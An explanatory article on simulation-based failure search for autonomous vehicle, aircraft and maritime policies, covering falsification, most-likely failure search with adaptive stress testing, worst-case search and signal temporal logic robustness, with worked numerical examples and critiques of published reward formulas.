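# Most-likely, worst-case and risk-sensitive failure search in testing autonomous policies

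## Testing an autonomous policy by searching for its failures in simulation

An autonomous policy is the decision-making part of a self-driving car, an aircraft, a ship or a robot. It takes in sensor readings and outputs steering, braking or thrust commands. Before a policy goes into service, engineers look for situations in which it fails, usually in simulation, where a crash uses computing time but does no physical harm.

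A policy can fail in an enormous number of ways in simulation, so testers have to decide which failures to search for. They can look for the most probable failure, the most harmful one, or one chosen by weighing harm against probability. These searches often find different failures of the same policy, so a list of failures is hard to interpret without knowing what the testers were searching for.

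### The parts of a test

The *system under test* is the policy together with the vehicle or machine it controls. A *disturbance* is anything the tester may vary in the simulation around that system. Stanford AI Lab's overview of the field gives sensor noise, the behaviour of other road users and the weather as examples.

In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested the driving software of a commercial autonomous truck. In their highway scene, a car merges into the truck's lane, and at every timestep the testers add an error to the position at which the truck perceives the car. The truck then has to brake for the car based on a slightly wrong position.

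A long run of wrong readings can end in a crash even if a single one may do no harm, so testers work with a *trajectory*, the whole sequence of disturbances over one simulated episode, written $\mathbf{x} = (x_1, \ldots, x_T)$. The word also refers to the resulting sequence of states, such as the positions and speeds of the two vehicles. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, write the simulator as a function $f$ that turns disturbances into states, $\mathbf{s} = f(\mathbf{x})$. They assume that the system and its environment stay fixed, so only the disturbances make episodes differ.

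The *disturbance model* $p(\mathbf{x})$ is a probability distribution that describes how likely each trajectory is in real operation. It can come from data or from expert judgement. In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) used data, training simulated drivers to imitate human ones in recordings of highway traffic. Measuring real sensor noise is expensive, and the noise differs from one hardware configuration to the next, so Warner and colleagues instead used the largest noise that a safety specification would permit. They modelled it as a bell curve that widens with distance. For a car 50 metres ahead, the standard deviation along the road is 2 metres. A sensor that meets the specification makes errors no larger than these, so the truck should be at least as safe on the road as in the test.

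The choice of model matters because every later claim that a failure is "likely" depends on it. If the model is deliberately pessimistic, the collision probability is a cautious bound on the crash rate, not a forecast of it.

The *safety requirement*, usually written $\psi$, rules out some bad event. For the truck, the bad event is contact with the car. For two aircraft, it might be coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same moment. A *failure* is a trajectory that violates the requirement, $f(\mathbf{x}) \notin \psi$. A single trajectory is enough to show that the system violates a requirement of this form. A requirement that something good must eventually happen is harder to refute, because the good event could still happen after any finite run ends.

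Whether a trajectory fails is a yes-or-no matter. Two numbers add detail:

- *Severity*, or loss, measures how bad a failure is. Warner and colleagues use the squared speed of the truck relative to the car at impact, so doubling the closing speed quadruples the severity.
- *Robustness* measures how far a trajectory is from violating the requirement. For collisions a common stand-in is the smallest gap between the vehicles during the episode. Versions built on temporal logic, a formal language for requirements about events over time, turn negative once the system violates the requirement.

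The smallest gap between the car and an obstacle measures how near a trajectory came to a failure, but not how severe the failure was. The gap is zero for both a scraped bumper and a crash at full speed, so a search that minimises it does not favour the crash.

### Black boxes

Most work in this field treats the system under test as a *black box*. The tester can feed in disturbances and observe the outcome but does not use the system's internals. Corso and colleagues apply the term when the inner workings are unknown or too complex to reason about. In *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) also apply it to systems whose makers conceal the internals, for instance to protect proprietary information. They study ships, which may combine subsystems from several companies.

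The alternative is *formal verification*, which uses the policy's internal workings to prove that no failure exists. Where it works, it is plainly better than any amount of testing. It works for small neural networks, but Corso and colleagues judge it generally infeasible for networks with millions or billions of parameters. O'Kelly and colleagues raise a further objection that would hold even if computers were far faster. A car can be hit by someone else whatever its driving policy, so no real car could be proven never to crash. Verification would have to exclude crashes for which the policy is not to blame, and deciding which those are is partly subjective.

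Black-box testing requires very little by comparison. Norden and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, need only one number from each simulation, a measure of how safe the episode was. But a black-box search that finds no failures does not prove that none exist.

### Why random simulation is too slow

The obvious way to test a policy is *Monte Carlo* simulation, which means drawing disturbances at random from $p(\mathbf{x})$, running the simulator and counting the failures. This works well for a policy that fails often. When Warner and colleagues tested a simple textbook car-following model, 40.1% of random runs ended in a collision. The commercial planner had no collisions in 2,000 runs, which took more than 26 hours.

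That result is less reassuring than it looks. If the true collision probability were 0.15% per run, there would still be about a one in twenty chance of seeing no collisions in 2,000 runs.

The arithmetic gets worse quickly as failures become rarer. Suppose each run fails with probability $p$ and the tester makes $N$ runs. The observed failure rate then scatters around $p$ with a relative error of about

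$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{Np}}.$$

O'Kelly and colleagues point out that the tester needs $N \approx 1/(p\,\epsilon^2)$ runs to bring this error down to $\epsilon$. If a failure has a probability of one in 10,000, seeing it once takes 10,000 runs on average, and estimating its probability to within 10% takes about a million. Warner and colleagues' random runs took about 47 seconds each, so a million of them would take one machine about a year and a half. Using more machines would shorten the wait but not reduce the total machine time.

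Road statistics suggest how rare the worst outcomes are. The U.S. Department of Transportation (2026), in *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*, put the American rate at 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, reports 220.6 million miles without a human driver through March 2026. Over that distance, its cars were in 0.01 crashes causing serious injury or death per million miles, against a benchmark of 0.23 for human drivers in the same areas. The rate for crashes with any reported injury was 0.71 per million miles, dozens of times the rate for serious ones. A tester who samples such a system at random will mostly see no crashes, will occasionally see a minor one, and may never see a serious one.

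Simulation helps somewhat because an episode can begin at a risky moment, such as a merge, and skip the uneventful miles before it. This reduces the driving to be simulated only by a constant factor, however, and a better policy can cancel that benefit because finding a failure takes more episodes. Liu and Feng (2022) describe the general problem in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*: as an event becomes rarer, an average run contains less information about it, and the amount of data needed grows dramatically.

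Testers therefore search for failures, using the results of earlier runs to decide which disturbances to try next and steering towards trajectories that came close to failing. The search is difficult because the space is so large. With ten possible disturbances at each of 50 timesteps, there are $10^{50}$ trajectories. In *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of how companies test driving systems, practitioners reported that they already use rare-event methods of this family and named high-dimensional scenario spaces as a key limitation.

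### The three standard tasks

Corso and colleagues divide the field into three tasks, and Sitorus and colleagues use the same division six years later. The most modest is *falsification*, which means finding any failure at all:

$$\text{find } \mathbf{x} \quad \text{such that} \quad f(\mathbf{x}) \notin \psi.$$

The disturbance model does not appear in this formula, so a falsifier can succeed by returning a failure that requires a very unlikely sequence of sensor errors. Such a failure can still be useful early in development, when engineers want to discover problems nobody had thought of.

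*Most-likely failure analysis* brings probability in. Among all the trajectories that fail, it looks for the one with the highest probability (or probability density, when disturbances vary continuously):

$$\arg\max_{\mathbf{x}} \; p(\mathbf{x}) \quad \text{such that} \quad f(\mathbf{x}) \notin \psi.$$

*Failure probability estimation* looks for a number instead of an example. It asks how often the system would fail if disturbances occurred as the model describes:

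$$P_{\text{fail}} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x} \sim p}\big[\mathbf{1}\{f(\mathbf{x}) \notin \psi\}\big].$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the trajectory fails and 0 otherwise, so its average is the probability of failure. Regulators and insurers would presumably care most about this probability, and Corso and colleagues connect it with acceptance and certification. When failures are rare, testers usually estimate it by *importance sampling*, in which they draw disturbances from a different distribution that produces more failures, then weight each result to correct for the change in distribution.

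None of these formulas accounts for severity. The requirement $\psi$ only separates trajectories that pass from those that fail, so a scraped bumper counts the same as a fatal pile-up. One could change the requirement so that only impacts above, say, 30 km/h count as failures, but somebody would have to choose the threshold, and all failures above it would still count the same.

Leaving out severity is slightly odd, because the subject comes from reliability engineering, where, as Sitorus and colleagues summarise it, the main reason to work out the effects of failures is to separate the severe ones from the mild ones. A tester who cares about harm has to add it to the objective explicitly.

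### Letting an agent choose the disturbances

One popular way to search builds the trajectory one disturbance at a time. The mathematical frame for this is a *Markov decision process*. At each timestep an agent observes the current state $s$ and picks an action $x$. The environment then moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s, x)$, and the agent receives a numerical reward $R(s, x)$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, and not on how the episode got there. *Reinforcement learning* is a family of trial-and-error methods for finding a rule that picks actions so as to make the total reward over an episode,

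$$R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \cdots,$$

as large as possible on average. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1.

The reinforcement learning agent here is the driver's opponent, not the driver, as readers familiar with its use in self-driving cars would expect. The agent's actions are the disturbances, and its environment includes the truck and the truck's own policy. Over many episodes, the agent tries different perception errors and increasingly chooses those that earn more reward.

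Corso and colleagues note that this approach handles long episodes and simulator randomness well, but it can need many runs and its training procedures are sometimes brittle. A black box can also hide part of the state from the agent. Sitorus and colleagues gave their agent a memory of earlier observations to deal with this.

The tester sets the aim of the search through the reward. A reward for collisions alone does not favor plausible disturbances over absurd ones. Adaptive stress testing (AST), the best-known method of this kind, also rewards disturbances that are probable under the model. Other reward functions favor violent impacts, or situations that merely look dangerous. Changing the reward can lead the agent to a different crash even when the simulator and the truck stay the same.

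### A running example

The following numbers are invented. A car cuts in front of an automated truck, and the tester can vary when the car moves over, how hard it then brakes and how accurately the truck perceives it. A real simulator would allow a vast number of trajectories. Suppose that here there are only five, each with one outcome:

| Trajectory | Outcome | Probability | Loss | Probability × loss |
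|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No contact | 0.9890 | 0 | 0 |
| B | Light touch | 0.0080 | 1 | 0.008 |
| C | Moderate crash | 0.0025 | 10 | 0.025 |
| D | High-speed crash | 0.0004 | 100 | 0.040 |
| E | Pile-up | 0.0001 | 200 | 0.020 |

The requirement is that the vehicles never touch, so B, C, D and E are failures, and their probabilities add up to $P_{\text{fail}} = 0.011$. Falsification could return any one of the four. The most-likely failure is B, the light touch, and the worst case is E, the pile-up. The last column adds up to an expected loss of 0.093 per episode. D contributes the most, 0.04, although it is neither the most probable failure nor the most harmful.

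## The most-likely failure: what it means and how it is searched for

In the running example, the table shows that B is the most-likely failure. A real simulator provides no such table, so adaptive stress testing (AST) uses reinforcement learning to search for the most-likely failure without a full list of failures.

Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) explain in *Adaptive Stress Testing* why probability matters in the search for failures. Other road users can force a crash on any policy, so a falsifier that ignores probability could return the same last-moment swerve by an oncoming car every time, and engineers would learn little from it. Ranking failures by probability moves such unlikely events down the list.

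### Turning the problem into a sum of rewards

Lee and colleagues assume that the chance of each disturbance depends only on the current state of the simulation. The probability of a trajectory is then the product of the probabilities of its steps, and the most-likely failure solves

$$\max_{x_1,\ldots,x_T}\ \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{such that} \quad f(\mathbf{x}) \notin \psi.$$

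A reinforcement learning agent cannot solve the problem in this form, because it maximises a sum and the objective here is a product. It also has no separate way of handling a constraint, so the reward has to include the condition that the trajectory fails.

Logarithms deal with the product:

$$\log \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid s_t) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid s_t).$$

The logarithm is an increasing function, so the trajectory with the highest probability also has the highest log-probability. Lee and colleagues attribute this step to the logarithm's convexity, but the logarithm is concave, and the step only requires it to be increasing. Logarithms also keep the numbers manageable. If each of fifty steps has a probability of 0.01, the probabilities multiply to $10^{-100}$, while their logarithms add up to about −230.

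The constraint becomes a penalty. Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021), in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, give the reward in its barest form:

$$R(s_t, x_t) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s_t \text{ is a failure} \\ -\infty & \text{if time runs out without a failure} \\ \log p(x_t \mid s_t) & \text{at every other step.} \end{cases}$$

In an episode that ends in failure, each disturbance adds its log-probability to the score and the failure itself adds zero, so the total is the log-probability of the whole trajectory. An episode that runs out of time without a failure scores minus infinity. The highest-scoring trajectory is therefore the most probable one that ends in failure.

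In practice testers replace the infinite penalty with a large finite one, and many add a hint about how close the episode came to failing. The penalty has to be large enough. With a penalty of 100, the five trajectories of the running example score as follows (the last column is for an error that comes up below):

| Trajectory | Log-probability | Total reward | Total with the step reward's sign reversed |
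|---|---|---|---|
| A, no contact | −0.01 | −100.01 | −99.99 |
| B, light touch | −4.83 | −4.83 | 4.83 |
| C, moderate crash | −5.99 | −5.99 | 5.99 |
| D, high-speed crash | −7.82 | −7.82 | 7.82 |
| E, pile-up | −9.21 | −9.21 | 9.21 |

B scores highest, as it should. With a penalty of only 3, A would score −3.01, higher than every failure, and the agent would learn not to disturb the truck.

Lee and colleagues set the discount factor to 1 because any smaller value gives later log-probabilities less weight, so the total no longer equals the log-probability of the trajectory. In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019) trained one of their agents with a factor of 0.99. Over 100 steps, that gives a disturbance at the end about 37% of the weight of one at the start, so an agent can reduce the penalty for an improbable disturbance by delaying it.

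### A sign slip in the literature

Anyone implementing AST should check the sign of the step reward. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) gives the reward for an ordinary step as $-g(a)$, where $a$ is the disturbance, and recommends making $g$ proportional to $\log P(a)$. The reward is then proportional to $-\log P(a)$, which is largest for the least likely disturbance. *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (Du and Driggs-Campbell, 2023) repeats the formula with the same description of $g$.

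With the sign reversed, as in the last column of the table, the best-scoring trajectory is E, the rarest. E is also the most harmful, but only because the rarest crash happens to be the worst one in this example. The agent would also score higher by prolonging an episode, since each additional improbable step would add to its score.

The slip probably comes from mixing two versions of the method. In one example, Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer define $g$ as a distance from the average disturbance. This distance grows as disturbances become less likely, so the minus sign is correct there. Lee and colleagues write the log-probability with the correct sign, as do *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020) and *Policy Validation*, a textbook chapter from 2022.

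*Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2019) has a different error in its penalty for missing a collision. The formula subtracts two constants whose stated values are negative, which turns the penalty into a bonus. The code was presumably correct, since the searches found collisions.

### Distance from the average as a stand-in for probability

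Some testers do not compute $\log p$ at all. In the crosswalk study, Koren and colleagues used the *Mahalanobis distance*, which measures how far a disturbance $x$ lies from the average disturbance $\mu$, scaled by how much disturbances usually vary:

$$M(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)}.$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ holds the variances of the components of $x$ and their correlations. For a single quantity, $M$ is just the number of standard deviations from the mean. For disturbances that follow a bell curve,

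$$\log p(x) = -\tfrac{1}{2} M(x)^2 + \text{constant},$$

so a smaller distance always means a likelier disturbance, provided that the spread stays the same.

That holds for a single step. Over a trajectory, the total reward matches probability only if it sums the *squared* distances, which neither of the early car studies did. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues used $-\log(1+M)$ as the step reward, and Koren and Kochenderfer used $-M$. Suppose one crash needs a single disturbance four standard deviations from the mean, and another needs four disturbances of 1.5 standard deviations each, with all other disturbances at their mean. The second crash is about 33 times as likely, but both rewards rank the first one higher. An agent trained on them can therefore choose one large disturbance over several smaller ones even when the smaller ones are more probable under the disturbance model.

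The crosswalk study also shows how much the answer can depend on the search method. A car approaches a crosswalk at 25 miles per hour, while the agent controls the pedestrians' movements and the errors in the car's measurements of them. Koren and colleagues compared two kinds of agent. *Monte Carlo tree search* builds a tree of the choices tried so far and runs more simulations on branches that have given good results, while still trying less-explored ones. *Deep reinforcement learning* trains a neural network to choose the disturbances.

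In the first scenario, tree search found a collision with a total reward of −131, and the neural network found one with −62. About 60 points of the tree search's penalty came from tiny sensor errors that contributed little to the crash. Each random seed the tree search picked set all parts of a disturbance at once, so it could not set the sensor noise to zero while keeping the pedestrian's path. It also used far more simulator steps, roughly 490 million over 100 runs, compared with 800,000 for the network.

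Even 800,000 steps is a lot to run in a detailed simulator. Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer first found a crash in a crude simulation of the crosswalk, then used it as a demonstration in a detailed one. The agent began near the end of the known crash and learned to cause a collision from there, then repeated this from earlier and earlier points until it reached the start. In one test, this took 25,600 steps in the crude simulator and 15,230 in the detailed one, compared with 44,800 detailed steps for a direct search.

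### Near-collisions between aircraft

Lee and colleagues applied AST to ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The Federal Aviation Administration was developing it to replace an older system, TCAS, and it was close to entering service. The failure they searched for was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

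The developers supplied ACAS X as compiled software with a hidden internal state. The tree search therefore chose seeds for the simulator's random number generator. Each seed determined a disturbance, and the simulator returned its likelihood. Replaying a sequence of seeds brought the simulation back to the same state.

The disturbances were the pilots' own manoeuvres before the system instructed them. Their probabilities came from a statistical model that MIT Lincoln Laboratory fitted to radar recordings of the whole national airspace. The sensors had no noise, and the pilots always obeyed, five seconds after the first instruction and three seconds after each later one.

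Lee and colleagues searched 100 encounters between two aircraft, with 2,000 iterations each, and found near-collisions in 18. They also searched 100 encounters between three aircraft, with 1,000 iterations each, and found near-collisions in 25. These figures measure how often the search succeeded, not how often ACAS X fails, because the researchers chose starting positions that were likely to lead to near-collisions and the search was designed to cause them. The other 82 two-aircraft encounters are not necessarily safe, because the search may have missed a failure.

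Plain Monte Carlo simulation, given the same computing time on the same laptop, found no near-collisions in the two-aircraft encounters.

In several two-aircraft cases, the aircraft crossed in altitude after the system had issued its instructions but before the pilots responded, so a pilot told to climb began from below the other aircraft. A more useful discovery involved three aircraft, which ACAS X coordinated in pairs. In rare cases, all three received conflicting messages and the same instruction, which kept them at the same altitude as they approached each other. The developers already knew about this problem and were working on it.

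A further experiment compared the two systems. Lee and colleagues ran two simulations side by side with the same seeds and rewarded the agent when one system failed and the other did not. In each direction they searched 2,700 encounters and kept the ten best trajectories from every encounter, which gave 27,000 trajectories per direction:

| System that failed | Near-collisions found | Encounters they came from |
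|---|---|---|
| ACAS X, while TCAS avoided one | 28 | 10 |
| TCAS, while ACAS X avoided one | 39 | 22 |

The last column is probably the fairer comparison, because several trajectories from one encounter may be close variants of each other. ACAS X performs better on either count. This agrees with ordinary simulation studies, in which ACAS X reduced the probability of a near-collision by 17% to 54%, depending on the set of encounters. The results were part of the case for certifying ACAS X, which the standards body RTCA accepted in September 2018.

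### What the most-likely failure bounds

Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer give two reasons to look for the most-likely failure. It exposes a weakness that engineers can fix, and the aircraft study supports this. Its likelihood is also an upper bound on the likelihood of any other single failure. *Policy Validation* concludes that if the most-likely failure looks extremely implausible, the tester can be more confident that the policy is safe.

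The bound holds for each failure separately, but not for all of them together. A policy with a million different failures, each with a probability of $10^{-8}$, fails on average once in every hundred episodes. A search for the most likely failure does not measure how many failures there are.

The gap can be much wider than that. If one of ten equally likely disturbances occurs at each of 50 timesteps, and episodes always run to the end, every trajectory has a probability of $10^{-50}$. The bound is therefore the same for a policy that fails on a single trajectory as for one that fails on all of them, so here it cannot distinguish an almost perfect policy from a useless one.

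The aircraft results are similar. One of the near-collisions that Lee and colleagues describe has a probability density of $5.3 \times 10^{-18}$ under the encounter model. In nearly six million encounters simulated from the same model, a later version of ACAS X had a near-collision in about 1 in 5,700. The two numbers are not directly comparable because a density is not a probability, but a reader who saw only the density would badly underestimate how often near-collisions occur.

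The inference in *Policy Validation* therefore also depends on failures being few or clustering tightly around the most likely one. This is true in the running example, where B alone accounts for 0.008 of the total failure probability of 0.011. A tester of a real system usually does not know whether it is true, and would need an estimate of the total failure probability to find out. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) estimates this total by mapping where failures lie, and then uses the same map to find the most-likely failure.

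The bound also has a practical problem, because it holds only for the true maximum, and a search returns only the most likely failure it found. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer acknowledge that AST can settle on a local optimum. In the crosswalk example, the tree search found a collision at −131, but the neural network found a more likely one at −62, so it would have been wrong to treat the tree search's result as an upper limit on how likely a collision could be.

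The most likely failure also depends on the starting state. Koren and Kochenderfer trained one agent over a range of starting positions and speeds for the same kind of scene. When they tested it at 32 fixed starting points, the most likely collision it found scored −98.85. When the starting points could vary, it found a likelier one, scoring −91.67, which a bound computed only from the fixed points would have missed.

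The bound does not depend on the severity of the failure. Lee and colleagues state that they do not distinguish between degrees of failure, and that once the search has found a failure, all further effort goes into making it more probable. This tends to favour mild failures, so a search for the most likely collision will often return a graze. Each departure from ordinary behaviour lowers the score, which gives the agent no reason to disturb the system more than is needed to cause a failure.

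### Units, timesteps and length

When disturbances vary continuously, any exact trajectory has probability zero, so the search has to maximise probability density instead. The density depends on how the tester describes the disturbance.

Suppose a pedestrian crosses a six-metre road at a speed that is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 3 metres per second. Every speed has the same density, so no collision is more likely than another. The tester could equally describe the same pedestrian by crossing time, which ranges from 2 to 6 seconds. The density is then $3/t^2$ for a crossing time of $t$ seconds, which makes the fastest crossing nine times as likely as the slowest. The most-likely failure can therefore depend on which variable the tester uses, although the total probability of failure is the same for both.

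A search for the most likely failure trajectory also tends to overlook slow failures that grow out of normal behaviour. With a finite list of possible disturbances, each additional step multiplies the trajectory's probability by a number no greater than 1. Suppose the most ordinary disturbance has a probability of 0.5 at every step. A crash that develops over 50 ordinary steps then has a probability of about $9 \times 10^{-16}$. A crash after ten steps, nine of them ordinary and one a one-in-a-million event, has a probability of about $2 \times 10^{-9}$, which is about two million times higher. The comparison favours the short crash because it ends the episode, so its probability covers every way the next 40 steps might have gone, while the long crash is one exact sequence.

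With densities, even the direction of this effect depends on the units. If a position error has a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, an error of exactly zero has a log-density of +1.38 when the tester measures in metres and −3.22 in centimetres. Each step with a near-zero error therefore raises the score in metres, which favours longer episodes, but lowers it in centimetres, which favours shorter ones. The choice of units doesn't affect comparisons between episodes of equal length, but AST episodes stop at the moment of failure and so vary in length. The Mahalanobis distance avoids this particular problem because the mean disturbance has a distance of zero in any units.

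The timestep matters for the same reason. Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer ran one crosswalk scenario both as 10 steps of half a second and as 50 steps of a tenth of a second, repeating each disturbance from the coarse version five times to convert it to the finer one. If each disturbance carries the same penalty per step in both versions, the same five seconds of pedestrian behaviour receives five times the total penalty in the finer one. Testers can correct for this by making disturbances at neighbouring timesteps depend on each other, but then the probability of the whole sequence is no longer a simple product over steps.

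### When there is no credible probability model

AST can rank failures by likelihood only if each disturbance has a probability. Du and Driggs-Campbell describe a case where these probabilities are hard to supply. Their agent controls the eight cars nearest to an automated vehicle on a three-lane highway, and each car can change lane to the left or right, accelerate, brake or keep its lane and speed. This gives $5^8 = 390{,}625$ combinations at every timestep, each of which needs a probability.

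The Mahalanobis distance doesn't work here because braking and changing lane have no meaningful average. Treating the cars as independent gives wrong probabilities. If each driver brakes 5% of the time, multiplying the eight frequencies puts the chance that all eight brake together at about 4 in 100 billion, although whole queues of cars brake at once every day. Du and Driggs-Campbell conclude that it may be infeasible to describe such a distribution fully or to find a suitable substitute. Without either, the most-likely failure is not well defined.

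One reply is to fit a model to data, such as the radar records behind the aircraft study or the highway recordings that O'Kelly and colleagues used. The number of combinations is manageable because a model can predict the first car's action, then the second car's given the first, and so on. This takes eight predictions with five options each and lets the cars' actions depend on each other.

It is hard to know whether the model is accurate just before a crash, because recordings contain plenty of ordinary driving and very little of those moments. An agent that searches for probable failures will also favour dangerous actions whose probability the model overestimates. For example, some of the near-collisions that Lee and colleagues found involved a pilot who suddenly climbed or dived towards another aircraft. They judged this even rarer in reality than in their model, which left out the traffic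 alerts that warn pilots beforehand.

The other reply is to use a specification as a bound, as Warner and colleagues did when they gave their truck the largest sensor noise that its safety specification allowed. This makes sense for estimating a cautious collision rate, but it can distort a ranking of failures. If the specification allows a standard deviation of 2 metres and the real figure is 1 metre, an error of 4 metres is a two-sigma event in the test and a four-sigma event on the road. Crashes caused by sensor errors then look too probable relative to crashes caused by other drivers. Other drivers have no such specification, and the nearest equivalent is traffic law, which they sometimes break.

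## The worst-case failure: the most harmful outcome within an allowed set

A search for the most probable collision tends to return a graze. A tester who wants to know how bad a crash could be can leave probability out of the objective. The search then maximises severity $L$, or minimises robustness $\rho$, over a set $\mathcal{X}$ of allowed disturbances:

$$\max_{\mathbf{x} \in \mathcal{X}} L(f(\mathbf{x})) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \min_{\mathbf{x} \in \mathcal{X}} \rho(f(\mathbf{x}), \psi).$$

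Worst-case search considers only trajectories in the allowed set and ignores how likely each one is, so a one-in-a-billion trajectory counts as much as an everyday one. In the running example, the pile-up E is the worst case when the tester allows all five trajectories. If the tester excludes anything rarer than one in 5,000, the worst case becomes D, the high-speed crash.

### The allowed set decides the answer

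Suppose two cars drive at 20 m/s, 20 metres apart, and the front car brakes to a stop. The rear car reacts after one second and then brakes at 6 m/s². The tester varies only how hard the front car brakes, up to some limit:

| Hardest braking allowed for the front car | Worst outcome | Impact speed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s² | Rear car stops 6.7 m short | none |
| 6 m/s² | Bumpers just touch | 0 m/s |
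| 8 m/s² | Crash | 10 m/s |
| 10 m/s² | Crash | 12.6 m/s |

The rear car follows the same policy in every row, and only the limit changes. Enlarging the allowed set can never make the worst case milder, and it usually lets a tester find a more harmful outcome. A worst-case result therefore means little unless testers state which set they allowed.

In this example, the harshest braking allowed always causes the worst outcome because the rear car follows a very simple rule. Real policies are less regular. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* that most test methods assume a driving system that passes a hard case will also pass easier ones. They tested eight open driving systems and found that most did not satisfy this and a related consistency property. A tester who tries only the extremes of the set can therefore miss the worst failure.

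The allowed set also defines what shape a disturbance may take over time. ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition for tools that test and verify control systems, includes a simulated car with an automatic gearbox. One requirement is that the gearbox stay in first gear for 2.5 seconds after shifting into it. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) includes random search as a baseline. When the teams could choose how to shape the throttle and brake signals, random search found a violation in one of ten attempts. Under a fixed format, in which each signal holds a level and then jumps to another, it found one in all ten attempts, after about 20 simulations on average.

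### Robustness in signal temporal logic

Many worst-case searches minimise robustness because testers can compute it directly from a written requirement. Testers can write these requirements in *signal temporal logic* (STL), a form of temporal logic for measured quantities such as distance and speed. A typical requirement is "The gap always stays at or above 2 metres".

For a simple comparison such as "gap ≥ 2", the robustness at one moment is the gap minus 2. "Always" takes the smallest robustness over the period, and "eventually" takes the largest. "And" takes the smaller of two values, "or" takes the larger, and "not" reverses the sign.

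Here are two invented episodes, with the gap in metres at each second:

| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Smallest gap | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episode 1 | 14 | 9 | 5 | 3.2 | 6 | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| Episode 2 | 14 | 8 | 3 | 1.5 | 4 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

Episode 1 meets the requirement with 1.2 metres to spare, and episode 2 violates it by half a metre. *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues, 2024) describes robustness as how much a trajectory could change before it violated the requirement. In episode 1, the gap could be up to 1.2 metres smaller at every moment and the car would still meet the requirement.

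Under this requirement, every collision has a robustness of −2, however violent it is. To find the most harmful crash, a tester has to include impact speed in the requirement or maximise severity directly.

Requirements that mix units cause another problem. One ARCH-COMP requirement for the gearbox car is that if the engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute (rpm) for 30 seconds, the car's speed must stay below 35 for the first 4 seconds. Its robustness is the larger of two numbers:

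$$\rho = \max\big(\text{peak rpm} - 3000,\;\; 35 - \text{peak speed}\big).$$

If the engine peaks at 3,400 rpm and the speed at 33, the two numbers are 400 and 2, so the robustness is 400. Raising the speed to 36 meets one of the two conditions for a failure, but the robustness stays at 400, so the search can't detect the progress. ForeSee, one of the competing tools, deals with this by measuring some parts of a requirement numerically and treating the others as true or false.

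### How optimisers lower the robustness

Most tools use the robustness of each simulated episode to choose the next disturbance. The minima and maxima in the formula make robustness non-smooth, which makes gradient descent hard, so the tools mostly rely on methods that need only the robustness values.

*Bayesian optimisation* fits a statistical model of how robustness depends on the disturbance and uses it to pick the most promising next test. Elimelech and colleagues note that the method relies on smoothness assumptions, which complicated requirements can violate.

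Other tools train a *surrogate*, a fast approximation of the simulator, and search that instead. Kundu, Gon and Ray (2025), in *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, train a neural network or a decision tree on simulated trajectories. With the neural network, their tool searches the surrogate for a failure and then checks it in the simulator. If the failure does not occur there, the tool excludes it and searches again.

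A surrogate method called FReaK had the strongest results in the 2025 competition. It fits a linear model to the simulations, calculates that model's least robust trajectory and tries it on the real system. *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) reports that FReaK made the gearbox car exceed a speed limit of 120 within the first 20 seconds in all ten runs, using 4.8 simulations on average. Random search failed to do so in ten runs of up to 1,500 simulations each.

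Eight tools entered in 2026, but FReaK did not. The organisers named no winner because the tools differ in their methods and in the requirements they can handle.

### Finding a violation, finding a worse one, and proving that none exists

People use "worst-case" for searches that establish quite different things.

The weakest is a search that stops at the first violation, as the ARCH-COMP tools typically do. In one such run, full throttle took the gearbox car to 120.2, for a robustness of −0.2. This shows that the car can exceed 120, but not by how much.

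A search can also continue after the first violation and try to lower the robustness further. It then returns the worst failure it found. The true worst case is at least that bad and may be much worse.

The tester needs a proof to show that nothing worse exists. They can attempt one with *reachability analysis*, which calculates every state the system could enter and requires a model of its dynamics. Elimelech and colleagues point out that the problem is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can solve every case. In practice, the method works for relatively simple systems or under special restrictions.

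An unsuccessful search can wrongly suggest that a controller is safe, as the steam condenser in ARCH-COMP shows. The condenser's pressure must stay within a narrow band. In 2025, FReaK found violations of this requirement in all ten of its runs, after about 45 simulations each, but in 2026 no tool that tried it found any.

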